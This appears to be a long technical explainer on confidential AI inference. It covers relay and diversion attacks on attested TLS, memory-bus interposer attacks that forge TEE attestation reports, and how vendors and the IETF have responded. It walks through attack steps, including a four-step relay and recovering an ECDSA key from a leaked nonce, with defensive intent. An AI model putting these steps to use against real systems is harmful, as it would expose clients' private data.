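A client can check every field of an attestation report and still send its data to the wrong machine. The report describes a confidential VM, but the client also needs to know that its encrypted connection ends inside that VM. Most such connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https web addresses. In TLS, the client and server agree on secret keys, and the server signs the exchange with a long-term key. A certificate links that key to a name, such as a web domain.

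Attested TLS combines TLS with attestation, so that the client learns what software is running on the server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two designs, Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). In both, the server sends attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate and signs with a temporary key, so the client never verifies whose server it has reached.

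### Diversion and relay

Suppose the Hamburg law firm wants to reach server A, which its provider runs in Frankfurt. An attacker controls part of the network between them and has a machine B elsewhere.

In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to B, which runs the same approved software in its own TEE. B's report is genuine, contains the firm's nonce and has the right measurements, so the client accepts it. If nobody has tampered with B, the software handles the contract as promised, but on another company's machine and perhaps in another country. If the attacker has broken B's TEE, they can read the contract. Sardar and colleagues warn that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could be used this way against every attested TLS connection.

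In a relay attack, B needs no TEE at all. If the report contains only the client's nonce, the attack takes four steps:

1. The client opens a connection and sends a nonce n. B answers in A's place.
2. B opens its own connection to A and forwards n.
3. A returns a genuine report with n in the free field.
4. B passes the report to the client, which finds nothing wrong and encrypts the contract with keys that it shares with B.

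Including the server's public key pk in the free field, as in the first example, prevents this as long as the matching private key stays secret.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described the relay in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, and called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. In his example, a user at a computer infected with malware asks its TPM for a record of how it booted. The malware forwards the request to the attacker's own machine, which has a genuine TPM and runs clean software. That TPM signs an accurate record of its own machine, and the user mistakes it for a record of the infected computer.

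One remedy Parno discussed was printing a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case so that the user could recognize that particular chip, but a cloud customer cannot see the case.

*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced RA-TLS, warned of the same problem in TLS, where a compromised machine could pass off a third system's properties as its own. RA-TLS therefore puts the information that links the report to the connection in the server's certificate, an approach that required few changes to existing TLS software. This addresses relaying but not diversion, because B can produce the same kind of certificate for itself.

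### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

A group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that relaying was still possible in current designs. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) studied intra-handshake attestation, in which the server sends its evidence during the handshake that sets up the connection. The researchers used ProVerif, which searches for attacks on an abstract model of a protocol. The simulated attacker can read, block and alter any message but cannot break the encryption. They started from a version of the protocol with diversion already fixed, so any attack they found would be a separate problem.

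The model tests whether the client and the genuine server are on the same connection. If the client accepts evidence ev on a connection with secret x, and the server issued ev on a connection with secret y, then a secure design guarantees

Client(ev, x) ∧ Server(ev, y) ⇒ x = y

In the relay attack x and y differ, because the client shares one secret with B and A shares another.

TLS produces several secrets, so the researchers defined three levels of binding. A TLS connection starts with a Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which the client picks a secret random number x and the server picks another, y. The client sends gˣ, the server sends gʸ, and both compute gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper can't. Level 1 ties the evidence to gˣʸ. Level 2 ties it to the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, and level 3 to the key that encrypts the data, such as the contract. A design that reaches a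 higher level also reaches the lower ones.

The group tested seven values for the report's free field. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list which systems used them:

| Content of the free field | Where it was used |
|---|---|
| The random number in the client's first TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, original design |
| A separate attestation nonce | No known product |
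| The early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | No known product |
| The server's public key | No known product |
| Nonce and early exporter | No known product |
| Nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, an industry prototype and Meta's updated design |
| Nonce, public key and early exporter | An early version of the IETF proposal |

ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reported that none of the mechanisms the group had analyzed reached even level 1. An attacker can forward a nonce. The early exporter doesn't depend on the server's reply, so it can't show which server completed the handshake. The public key helps only until someone obtains the matching private key.

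A binding that includes a secret from the connection would work better. Let s₁ be the secret the client shares with B, and s₂ the secret B shares with A. A's report contains H(n ‖ s₂), but the client checks for H(n ‖ s₁), so the check fails even if B has stolen A's signing key. The researchers proposed a fix of this type, which reaches level 2.

They doubt that intra-handshake attestation can reach level 3 by itself. The key for the contract depends on a hash of the whole handshake up to the server's final message, and the evidence is part of that handshake, so the evidence would have to contain a value that depends on the evidence. Post-handshake attestation avoids this circular dependency because the server requests its report only after the handshake is complete.

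*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes another approach, TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's public value Y = gʸ in the evidence. The client computes the same hash from the reply it received. B could forward Y, but without y it couldn't compute the connection's keys. B also can't get evidence for a value of its own, because TLSLatch attests Y only if it belongs to an active connection on the protected machine. Sardar's group argues that a binding needs a shared secret to prevent relaying, and Y is public. TLSLatch's security therefore depends heavily on the check that Y came from inside the VM.

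### What the attacker needs

A relay requires a position between client and server, which an outsider may find hard to get. But inference providers and infrastructure operators, whom confidential inference is supposed to keep out, already have that position because the traffic passes through their own load balancers.

If the attestation report covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the server's temporary private key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697*, the public record of the vulnerability, lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks (which exploit a processor's speculative work) as ways to extract it. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) adds that an operator may supply the key from outside when the VM starts, so a copy exists outside the VM. Bad random numbers could also make a key guessable. Sardar and colleagues mention a bug in AMD's Zen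 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though they don't claim that it broke any attested TLS product.

An attacker who steals a server's private key once can impersonate the server from another machine until the key changes, unless the attestation is bound to the connection's secret. Ordinary TLS also fails when a server's private key leaks, but Sardar argues that attestation then adds little and gives a false sense of security. The comparison with TLS still has some force as an objection, because an attacker who can extract a key from a TEE may be able to extract prompts as well. The binding also would not help the law firm in the first example, which encrypts the contract directly to pk, because anyone with the matching private key could decrypt a recording of the request without relaying anything.

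Sardar and colleagues consider attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, based on a comparison of severity scores. The vulnerability they report scores 7.5 out of 10, while several hardware attacks have lower scores or none. This comparison is weak evidence. For example, TEE.fail has no score, and chip makers exclude such physical attacks from their security guarantees. The researchers have released their formal models but no working exploit, and they took no data from any real system.

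### The vendors' responses

The researchers first reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. CVE-2026-33697 formally concerns versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute on private data. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* publicly acknowledged the weakness in February 2026, but there was no patch when the CVE record came out in March. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic later announced a redesign with level 2 binding. In August, Cocos AI disclosed two more critical flaws. One let its verifier accept AMD evidence with an empty free field, which meant the evidence wasn't tied to any connection.

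According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), older versions of Contrast, which runs containers inside confidential VMs, accepted any valid report with the right measurements and firmware, regardless of which machine produced it. An attacker who could intercept the traffic only had to be able to forge reports or extract secrets on one TEE machine, which could be the attacker's own. The attack could therefore work even if the customer's server was in a guarded building and untouched.

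Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems, lets customers list the identifiers of AMD chips they know are in a trusted place, and it rejects reports from any other chip. If the list is empty, Contrast accepts every chip. The list only helps customers who run the hardware or can inspect it, and the law firm can do neither.

The record implies that version 1.16.0 solves the problem, but Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast remained vulnerable. The two sides are probably describing different attacks. A list of chips stops a forged report from an unknown machine, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the temporary key of a listed machine. Edgeless Systems says its hash of the VM's public key and a nonce binds the attestation to a specific TLS session, a claim disputed in the formal analysis.

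Trail of Bits missed the relay attack when it reviewed Private Processing, Meta's attested inference system for WhatsApp. Sardar notes that the reviewers used no formal methods, which one of them confirmed. Meta has since added a separate nonce and the server's public key to its specification, so an attacker can no longer succeed just by forwarding a number. The researchers still consider the system vulnerable if the server's key leaks.

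Other developers gave up the approach. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype in July, and the software company Privasys switched to post-handshake attestation on September 4, a day after publishing five advisories.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called confidential computing broken. Anjuna sells a competing design, but it is right that the fault lies in one method of linking a report to a connection and that the chips' signatures still work.

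### Why the operator needs a separate identity

Even if the attestation is perfectly bound to the connection, it shows only that the client has reached some confidential VM with the approved measurements. Every machine that runs the same software has the same measurements, so the client cannot use them to distinguish an honest provider from a stranger who downloads and runs the provider's software.

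The client therefore has to identify the operator by a key that only the operator controls, certified by an authority the client trusts. The certified key and the attested VM must also take part in the same connection, or an attacker could combine one machine's certificate with another machine's attestation evidence. When the client requires both on one connection, it rejects a stranger's machine, which lacks the operator's key, and any unprotected machine of the operator's, which can't produce a valid attestation report.

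| What the client checks | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|
| Attestation alone | Send the client to any machine that runs the approved software, including one with broken hardware or in another country |
| Certificate alone | Read everything, if the attacker is the operator, has broken into its server or has stolen its key |
| Both, on the same connection | Send the client to another machine with the same operator's key, or read the data if one of those machines has a compromised TEE |

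An ordinary web certificate often names only a domain, which identifies the inference provider, not the infrastructure operator. The provider can install its certificate on a server in Shanghai as easily as on one in Frankfurt, so the firm would know whom to hold responsible but not where its contract went.

The operator could instead vouch for particular machines, as Apple does with the certificates for its nodes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organization that has the hardware endorse it in this way. It argues that diverting a connection is a threat only if the connection reaches a machine on which physical attacks are feasible, so proof that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organization is enough. That may be right for secrecy, but if a client must keep its data in the EU, diversion to a machine outside the EU is a problem even if the machine is intact.

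Another defense is to include a unique hardware identifier in the evidence. An IETF draft on the security of attestation attributes the diversion attacks to the lack of one. Participants in the IETF discussions have asked where clients would get a trustworthy list of these identifiers.

### The IETF's SEAT group

The IETF's work on attested TLS began in the group that maintains TLS and then moved to a new group, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT). Sardar, who argued for creating SEAT, describes it as the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter.

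The IETF draft *SEAT Use Cases* (June 2026) lists security goals for any protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The evidence, or a verifier's verdict on it, should be cryptographically bound to the specific connection to prevent relaying. Protocol authors should state which goals their protocol meets and explain how.

The competing protocol drafts differ mainly in when the server attests:

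| Time of attestation | What has to change | Attacks that Sardar's group reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Certificate issuing and the application | Replay of old evidence, diversion |
| During the handshake | TLS itself and the application | Diversion, relay |
| After the handshake | The application | None known as of April 2026 |

The authors withdrew the original intra-handshake proposal on July 23. A successor adds post-handshake attestation, so a client can check the server again during a long connection. Sardar and colleagues argue that the successor's new binding still contains no shared secret and so doesn't prevent relaying. They also argue that if the later check is sufficient, attesting during the handshake only adds complexity. Clients that need just one check could make it right after connecting, before sending any data.

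Sardar has a stake in this as a co-author of expat, the rival post-handshake draft. But the ESORICS security conference accepted the relay findings after peer review, and several IETF participants reproduced them independently. The case for expat is less complete, because its formal analysis was still under way in April and a lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than a proof.

All these texts are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months and can change at any time, so a vendor can't yet claim to follow a finished standard. The use-cases draft also leaves appraisal policies out of scope. Even with a finished protocol, each client would have to decide which software, hardware and operators to accept.

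## Memory-bus attacks from TEE.fail to DDRop: forged attestations

Tying an attestation report to the right connection does not help if somebody can forge the report. All the checks so far depend on the processor keeping its signing keys secret and accurately recording what it has loaded. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that break one or both of these conditions: WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop. Each uses an interposer board between a server's processor and one of its memory modules.

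Equipment of this kind used to be expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, recorded the traffic between a processor and its memory. They could not read the encrypted data, but the addresses were unencrypted and showed how the protected program used its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that such a setup cost about $170,000, and that they built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

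### Why encrypted memory reveals repetition

TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX all encrypt memory deterministically. If K is the key, A the physical address and P the data, the memory module receives

C = E(K, A, P)

The encryption depends on the memory address, so the same data produce different ciphertexts at different addresses. But *TEE Anchor* explains that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who records the ciphertext can't decrypt it, but can tell when the data at that address have returned to an earlier value.

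That is a serious leak when P has few possible values. For example, if a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at a fixed address, an observer who learns which ciphertext means "yes" can read every later answer without the key.

Programs that sign messages can leak in the same way. Intel's attestation uses a signature method called ECDSA, in which the program picks a secret random number k for each signature. It typically processes k a few bits at a time, and at each step it copies an entry from a small table. If a step handles four bits, the table has only 16 entries. The TEE.fail researchers compiled a dictionary of what the encrypted entries look like, matched the traffic against it and so recovered k. For a signature (r, s) on a message with hash z, the private key d is then

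d = (s·k − z) / r (mod n)

where n is a fixed public number. Everything on the right except k is public, so one signature is enough.

The older SGX for ordinary PCs resisted this. It added a value v that changed with every write:

C = E(K, A, v, P)

Two writes of the same data then look unrelated. The processor must also detect when someone restores an old v together with the old data. This requires a tree of checks that covers the whole memory and has its top inside the chip. In a tree with eight branches at each node and one leaf for every 64 bytes, 512 MB of memory needs about 8 levels and 1 TB about 12, and a read may have to check several of them. Chuang and colleagues describe the weaker encryption on servers as a tradeoff for raising the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

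### Four attacks compared

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop change what the memory stores or returns. In all four, the attacker also controls the host's software, as a dishonest operator would.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Server SGX | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
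| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | $50 | Server SGX, SEV-SNP | Intel's provisioning key, access to protected SGX memory, forged SEV-SNP reports |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel's provisioning certification key, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential VM |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | On TDX, another VM's memory and a forged launch measurement |

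Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that WireTap recovered the signing key from Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs quotes. Recovering the key took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

Battering RAM's board behaves normally while the server checks its memory at startup. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attacker then flips a switch, and the board redirects protected addresses to other locations. All SGX enclaves on a server share one memory key, so the researchers could move ciphertext from a victim's enclave into their own and read it there. Keysight (2025) explains that on AMD machines, the researchers captured the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate VM and replayed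 it while starting a malicious one. AMD's security processor then attested the malicious VM as genuine. De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) say this worked on fully updated AMD systems.

On October 22, 2025, Keysight wrote that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 memory or to TDX. Six days later, TEE.fail applied to both. Intel says it affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6. The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which vouches for a machine's attestation key, from a server that Intel's verification rated fully up to date. The Ritual employee's essay says this takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, repeats a figure of three minutes, and both times are short enough to fit into a maintenance visit.

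On AMD's Zen 5 processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. It did not extract AMD's attestation key. The OpenSSL code was constant-time, meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the secret, and AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. Neither protects against a device on the memory bus, which reads the ciphertext directly. In an inference service, the obvious key to target this way is the private key that decrypts prompts. On an SGX machine, the researchers did extract a key used for decryption.

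### DDRop and old data

Servers also lost freshness protection, so the processor can't detect whether encrypted memory holds the latest value or an earlier one. DDRop exploits this with an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor. The old contents remain and still decrypt correctly. Earlier DDR5 interposers slowed the memory bus, which made them easier to notice, but De Meulemeester and colleagues run theirs at full speed.

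On TDX, DDRop targets the table that determines which physical memory each VM can reach. Intel's TDX module writes empty entries when it sets up a new part of this table. If DDRop discards those writes, that part keeps whatever the attacker had already left in memory, and the attacker's VM can reach any address in the server.

The researchers used this in two ways. First, in TDX's default mode, called logical integrity, they corrupted the settings of a victim's VM. The altered settings decrypt to random noise, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on the debug flag, and it takes two attempts on average. The hypervisor can then copy the VM's memory through Intel's debugging interface and restore the original settings. A client that checks the debug flag before or after the attack, as Intel advises, sees nothing wrong.

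The other use was to forge a measurement. The attacker starts a VM with any software, overwrites its launch measurement with that of an approved program, and requests a report. The TDX module then issues a valid report. The attack also works in TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode. That mode detects tampering between VMs with different keys, but here the attacker is changing a VM under its own key.

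A DDRop forgery carries a genuine signature from a key that never left the processor, so the attacker needs the modified server to produce each forgery. An attacker who steals a PCK with TEE.fail can use it on any computer, even after removing the interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues also interfered with protected memory on SGX and SEV-SNP, but they report forged attestation only for TDX.

### One stolen key at an inference provider

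Suppose the Hamburg law firm's inference provider has a stolen PCK and runs its model on a server with no TEE. The firm's client software sends its nonce n, and the server creates a key pair with public key pk. The provider writes a quote that lists the approved measurements and H(pk ‖ n), signs it with an attestation key it generated itself, and uses the stolen PCK to certify that key.

The certificate chain leads to Intel because the PCK's certificate is real. The firmware level is current because the key came from an updated machine. The provider can copy the approved measurements from a public log and set the debug flag to off. The nonce is also correct, so the client encrypts the contract to pk and the provider reads it.

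Attestation was supposed to settle the first two of the five things the firm wanted to know, whether the chip is genuine and what software it runs. Both answers are now false, and so is any conclusion about privacy that the firm drew from them. Reproducible builds don't help, because the published program isn't the one running. Binding the quote to the connection's secret doesn't help either, because the provider's server really is at the other end. TEE.fail forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements to show how little the signature meant, and Intel's verification software gave the quote the highest rating.

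One key can certify any number of fake machines. They would probably share one platform identifier, so a client that kept records might notice that a provider with hundreds of servers always presented the same identifier, but few clients are likely to check.

When machines share secrets, a forged attestation can also endanger data on machines that nobody has tampered with. TEE.fail attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes all hold the same master key inside SGX, and obtained that key by breaking into one node. In Cohere's encrypted vaults, a confidential VM similarly gives the keys for decrypting prompts to any VM that passes attestation. On the Intel machines, an operator with a forged quote could perhaps obtain those keys and read requests that customers had sent to properly protected servers.

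### What TEE.fail showed about NVIDIA's attestation

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from any NVIDIA GPU. They combined it with a forged TDX quote to get two applications past NVIDIA's check while the workloads ran without TEE protection. The applications were a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model.

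This is the two-machine deception described for Cohere's service. The defense against it depends on the measured software in the confidential VM, but if the processor's quote is forged, that software may not be running anywhere. A provider could then answer challenges with a single GPU in confidential mode and process every prompt on unprotected GPUs.

Both applications used dstack, the framework behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice's encrypted mode. The researchers say the forged quotes break TDX's guarantees for every system built on it. For Apple's servers in Google's data centers, a stolen Intel key would supply only part of the evidence Apple requires for the most sensitive components.

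### The manufacturers' reply

The TEE.fail researchers informed Intel in April 2025, NVIDIA in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel and AMD replied, as described earlier, that such attacks are outside their threat model. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cited its 2021 paper on the limits of its memory encryption. Intel also mentioned a potential attack, reported by the security company Fortanix, that would replay old memory contents. Intel therefore knew of the general weakness about a year before DDRop.

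Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, for the attacks of September 2025. This fits Intel's threat model, but customers who rely on the catalog to find vulnerable machines may get no warning.

The reply is reasonable for a guarded data center. The Ritual employee's essay describes Google's sites as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in the device, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and several people might notice or talk. TDX still stops an administrator with only remote access and a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, who are more likely threats for most customers. Nothing that Fireworks, Phala or NEAR AI has reported about its 2026 breach suggests that anyone touched a server.

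The reply fails when the operator is the suspect. Companies such as Cohere sell confidential inference as protection from whoever runs the machines, but the operator controls physical access to them. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to install an interposer, which takes only one short visit.

An inference provider that rents confidential VMs from Google can't open the servers they run on, as it could if it kept its own servers in a rented cage. But it could still buy a server, extract the attestation key on its own premises and forge quotes with it.

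*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes a more modest case for the technology from Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties altogether, and sees the point of confidential computing as making it too technically difficult to force a cloud company to hand over its customers' data. That aim is defensible, but narrower than a promise that the operator cannot read prompts.

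### Revocation and repair

If someone discovers that a PCK has leaked, Intel can revoke its certificate, and clients that check the revocation list will reject whatever the key signs. But a leak is hard to discover, because a listening device leaves no trace in the machine's measurements and a careful thief will not publish forged quotes with absurd contents. Manufacturers have also been slow to act on known weaknesses. Unmitigated Risk notes that in 2022, vulnerable SGX platforms kept a trusted status for months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. Revoking every machine vulnerable to TEE.fail would mean revoking essentially all TDX servers.

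A firmware update helps only if the thief no longer has access to the machine. The PCK depends on the firmware level, so an update gives the machine a new PCK, and clients that require the new level reject the old one. A thief who still has access can extract the new key too.

| Change | What it would prevent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode or firmware fix | Nothing on its own, because the weakness is in the memory encryption hardware | Intel has said microcode cannot fix it, and AMD planned no mitigation for TEE.fail |
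| TDX's cryptographic integrity mode | DDRop's attacks on other customers' VMs, though not its forged measurements | Optional on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 |
| Memory encryption that changes with every write and checks freshness | Dictionaries of ciphertext and replays of old data | Needs new processors, and *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for them |
| Chips that resist physical tampering | Depends on the design | Research projects, and some products that do not run confidential VMs |

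Intel recommends the cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. The mode can't stop TEE.fail, which only reads memory-bus traffic and so changes nothing that an integrity check could detect.

*AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reported that AMD was building physical protection into its Versal Gen 2 chips. These are reprogrammable chips, not the EPYC server processors that run SEV-SNP. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a longer-term project, is developing open hardware that regenerates its signing key from tiny variations in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. That part alone is a four-year program. The Ritual employee expects the weakness in current processors to last as long as the hardware does.

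### Who can touch the machine

Physical security is not enough, because some attackers can forge reports without physical access. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) described a software-only attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious host reroutes the security processor's memory traffic to a device it controls, preventing important protections from starting. The host can then read a confidential VM's memory or forge its attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) also used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. An operator could mount such attacks remotely, though manufacturers do treat attacks by host software as their responsibility and can sometimes fix the flaws.

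The interposer attacks leave fewer options, and services that depend on TEEs have mostly responded by restricting which machines they accept. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled which operators could join or began to do so.

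Without such a restriction, the security of the provider's own building is not enough. The client accepts a quote from any machine with a valid Intel certificate, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* observes that the quote looks the same whether the server is in a large cloud company's data center or in a garage. Whether the law firm can trust an attestation therefore depends on who has physical access to any machine its client would accept. It also depends on past owners, because a key that someone copied before a server reached a guarded building keeps working until Intel revokes it or clients stop accepting the old firmware.

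## Proof of Cloud: tying an attestation to a known data center

A client could defend itself against forged reports by accepting only machines in guarded data centers, but Intel's signature doesn't show which machines those are. Several proposals therefore add a signature from the infrastructure operator. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software and runs some of its own services in TEEs, calls this approach Proof of Cloud and argues that it requires no new trust. Anyone who relies on TDX in a cloud already trusts the cloud company not to attach interposers to its own servers, and the extra signature at least identifies the company.

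Rezabek and colleagues, several of whom work at Flashbots, published the most detailed proposal, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), in October 2025 and have since revised it. DCEA uses a TPM as a second source of evidence about how a confidential VM booted. Intel vouches for the TEE, and the cloud company for the TPM.

### Two reports on one boot

Suppose the law firm's inference provider says it rents a confidential VM from Google. In DCEA's managed setting, the cloud company runs the host software, including a virtual TPM for each VM. The check has six steps:

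1. The cloud company certifies the TPM's endorsement key. The TPM has a signing key that traces back to it, with public half a.
2. The client sends a nonce n.
3. The VM asks the TPM to sign its boot registers together with n.
4. The VM requests a TEE report whose free field covers n and a. If the client also needs the encryption key pk, the field could contain H(pk ‖ n ‖ a).
5. The verifier follows one chain of signatures to Intel and the other to the cloud company. It looks for n in both reports and confirms that the TEE report names the key that signed the TPM report.
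6. The verifier checks that both reports describe the same boot.

The last step is possible because TDX and the TPM measure many of the same components. The values are not identical, though, because TDX combines in one register what the TPM spreads over several. Suppose that the boot log lists a component with hash x in TPM register 1 and another with hash y in register 7. Starting from zero, the registers become

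register 1 = H(0 ‖ x)

register 7 = H(0 ‖ y)

RTMR0 = H(H(0 ‖ x) ‖ y)

The verifier takes x and y from the log and recomputes all three. If somebody has altered the log, the results won't match the signed values.

### Combining reports from two machines

The inference provider might really run the VM on a server in a garage, where it can attach an interposer. It rents a second machine from Google and sends the client the garage machine's TEE report with the Google machine's TPM report. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. Both signatures are valid, but the contents might compare like this:

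| What is measured | TEE report, garage machine | TPM report, Google machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD: Google's firmware | Register 0: Google's firmware | Agree |
| Firmware data and settings | RTMR0: secure boot off | Registers 1 and 7: secure boot on | Disagree |
| Kernel and boot parameters | RTMR1: approved kernel | Registers 2 to 5: approved kernel | Agree |
| Operating system's programs | RTMR2: approved programs | Registers 8 to 15: approved programs | Agree |

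The verifier rejects the pair because of the second row. The first row offers little protection. Google publishes its firmware, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by a Ritual employee, points out that anyone can run that firmware in a basement. Rezabek and colleagues also consider register 0 too common to identify a machine, and Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* warns that its register 0 is non-standard.

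A more careful provider would boot both machines with the same software and settings, and every row would agree.

DCEA's next defense is the TPM key named in the TEE report. The garage VM should name its own TPM's key, which Google has not certified. But the provider controls the garage host and can forward the VM's TPM requests to the Google machine. The VM would then record the Google machine's key as if that TPM were local. To prevent this, the Google machine's TPM must reject signing requests from outsiders.

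### When the suspect runs the host

DCEA's second setting is a rented bare server, on which the tenant installs the host software. A dishonest tenant could install a virtual TPM that signs for a machine in a garage, so DCEA also uses the server's physical TPM. When the host starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the firmware, the host's operating system and the virtual TPM program into registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM. The virtual TPM's signing key works only while those registers have approved values. The physical TPM also signs a hash of that key's public half, which completes the chain:

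cloud company's certificate → physical TPM → approved host software → virtual TPM's key → TEE report

If the tenant changes the virtual TPM so that it serves a machine in the garage, register 18 changes and the key stops working. An unmodified virtual TPM should answer only VMs on its own machine, but someone has to confirm this by reading the approved host software. Rezabek and colleagues therefore want the hypervisor and BIOS to be open source. The client also learns which hypervisor is running, and this helps against hosts that spy on a VM's memory accesses.

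Flashbots adds that a time limit on answers can expose a distant relay. A nearby relay would go undetected, because forwarding a request within Germany adds only a few milliseconds to the roughly 0.3 to 0.55 seconds that the TPMs in the DCEA tests took to sign a report.

Rezabek and colleagues consider six things an attacker who controls the host might do:

| Attacker's action | Setting | Main defense |
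|---|---|---|
| Relay TPM requests to an honest machine | Bare server | Nonces in both reports, and a TPM key that works only with approved host software |
| Forge a TPM report or insert false register values | Both | The TPM's signature |
| Hide a mismatch between the two sets of registers | Both | Comparing the measurements |
| Intercept traffic between the VM and the TPMs | Bare server | Signatures that reveal any change |
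| Substitute another machine's certificate or key | Bare server | The key's hash in the TEE report, and the certificate chain |
| Run a modified virtual TPM | Bare server | The changed measurement disables the key |

Rezabek and colleagues don't consider relay attacks in the managed setting because the cloud company runs the host there. But the law firm can't tell which setting its provider uses. A provider with a server in a garage could claim to use a managed VM and relay a TPM report from a rented one that booted the same software. A list of the cloud company's chips would be a simpler defense, because the garage server's chip wouldn't be on it.

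### The formal proof and its assumptions

Rezabek and colleagues prove DCEA secure by comparing it with an imaginary TEE that always reports correctly whether it is in the cloud. They show that nobody can tell the real protocol from the imaginary device, even if an attacker controls the host. In the key step, a relay fails because the TPM doesn't release its signing key to the wrong software. If a verifier accepts the evidence, the VM and the TPM were on the same physical machine. The proof doesn't cover where that machine is, which the client learns only from the cloud company's certificate.

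The proof also assumes that the attacker can't forge a signature from Intel's hardware. An operator with an extracted attestation key can sign a forged report that names any TPM key. The operator would still need a matching TPM report from the cloud, but this may not make the forgery much harder, since anyone can rent a cloud machine.

The other assumptions are that the cloud company doesn't tamper with its own hardware, that it certifies only TPMs in its data centers, that nobody tampered with a server before it arrived, and that the company erases sensitive keys when a server leaves. Rezabek and colleagues defend the assumption that the company won't tamper with its hardware on economic grounds, because a cloud company that attacked its customers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is plausible for mass spying, but less so for a single secret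 government order. If the TPM evidence is worthless, the client is no worse off than with ordinary TDX attestation.

### What the prototype costs

Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud, the only one of five providers they compared that fully supported both settings. They timed the parts separately, 500 times each. A report from a virtual TPM took about 0.3 seconds, a TDX report on Google Cloud about 0.05 seconds, and the comparison about 0.2 seconds:

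0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 ≈ 0.6 seconds

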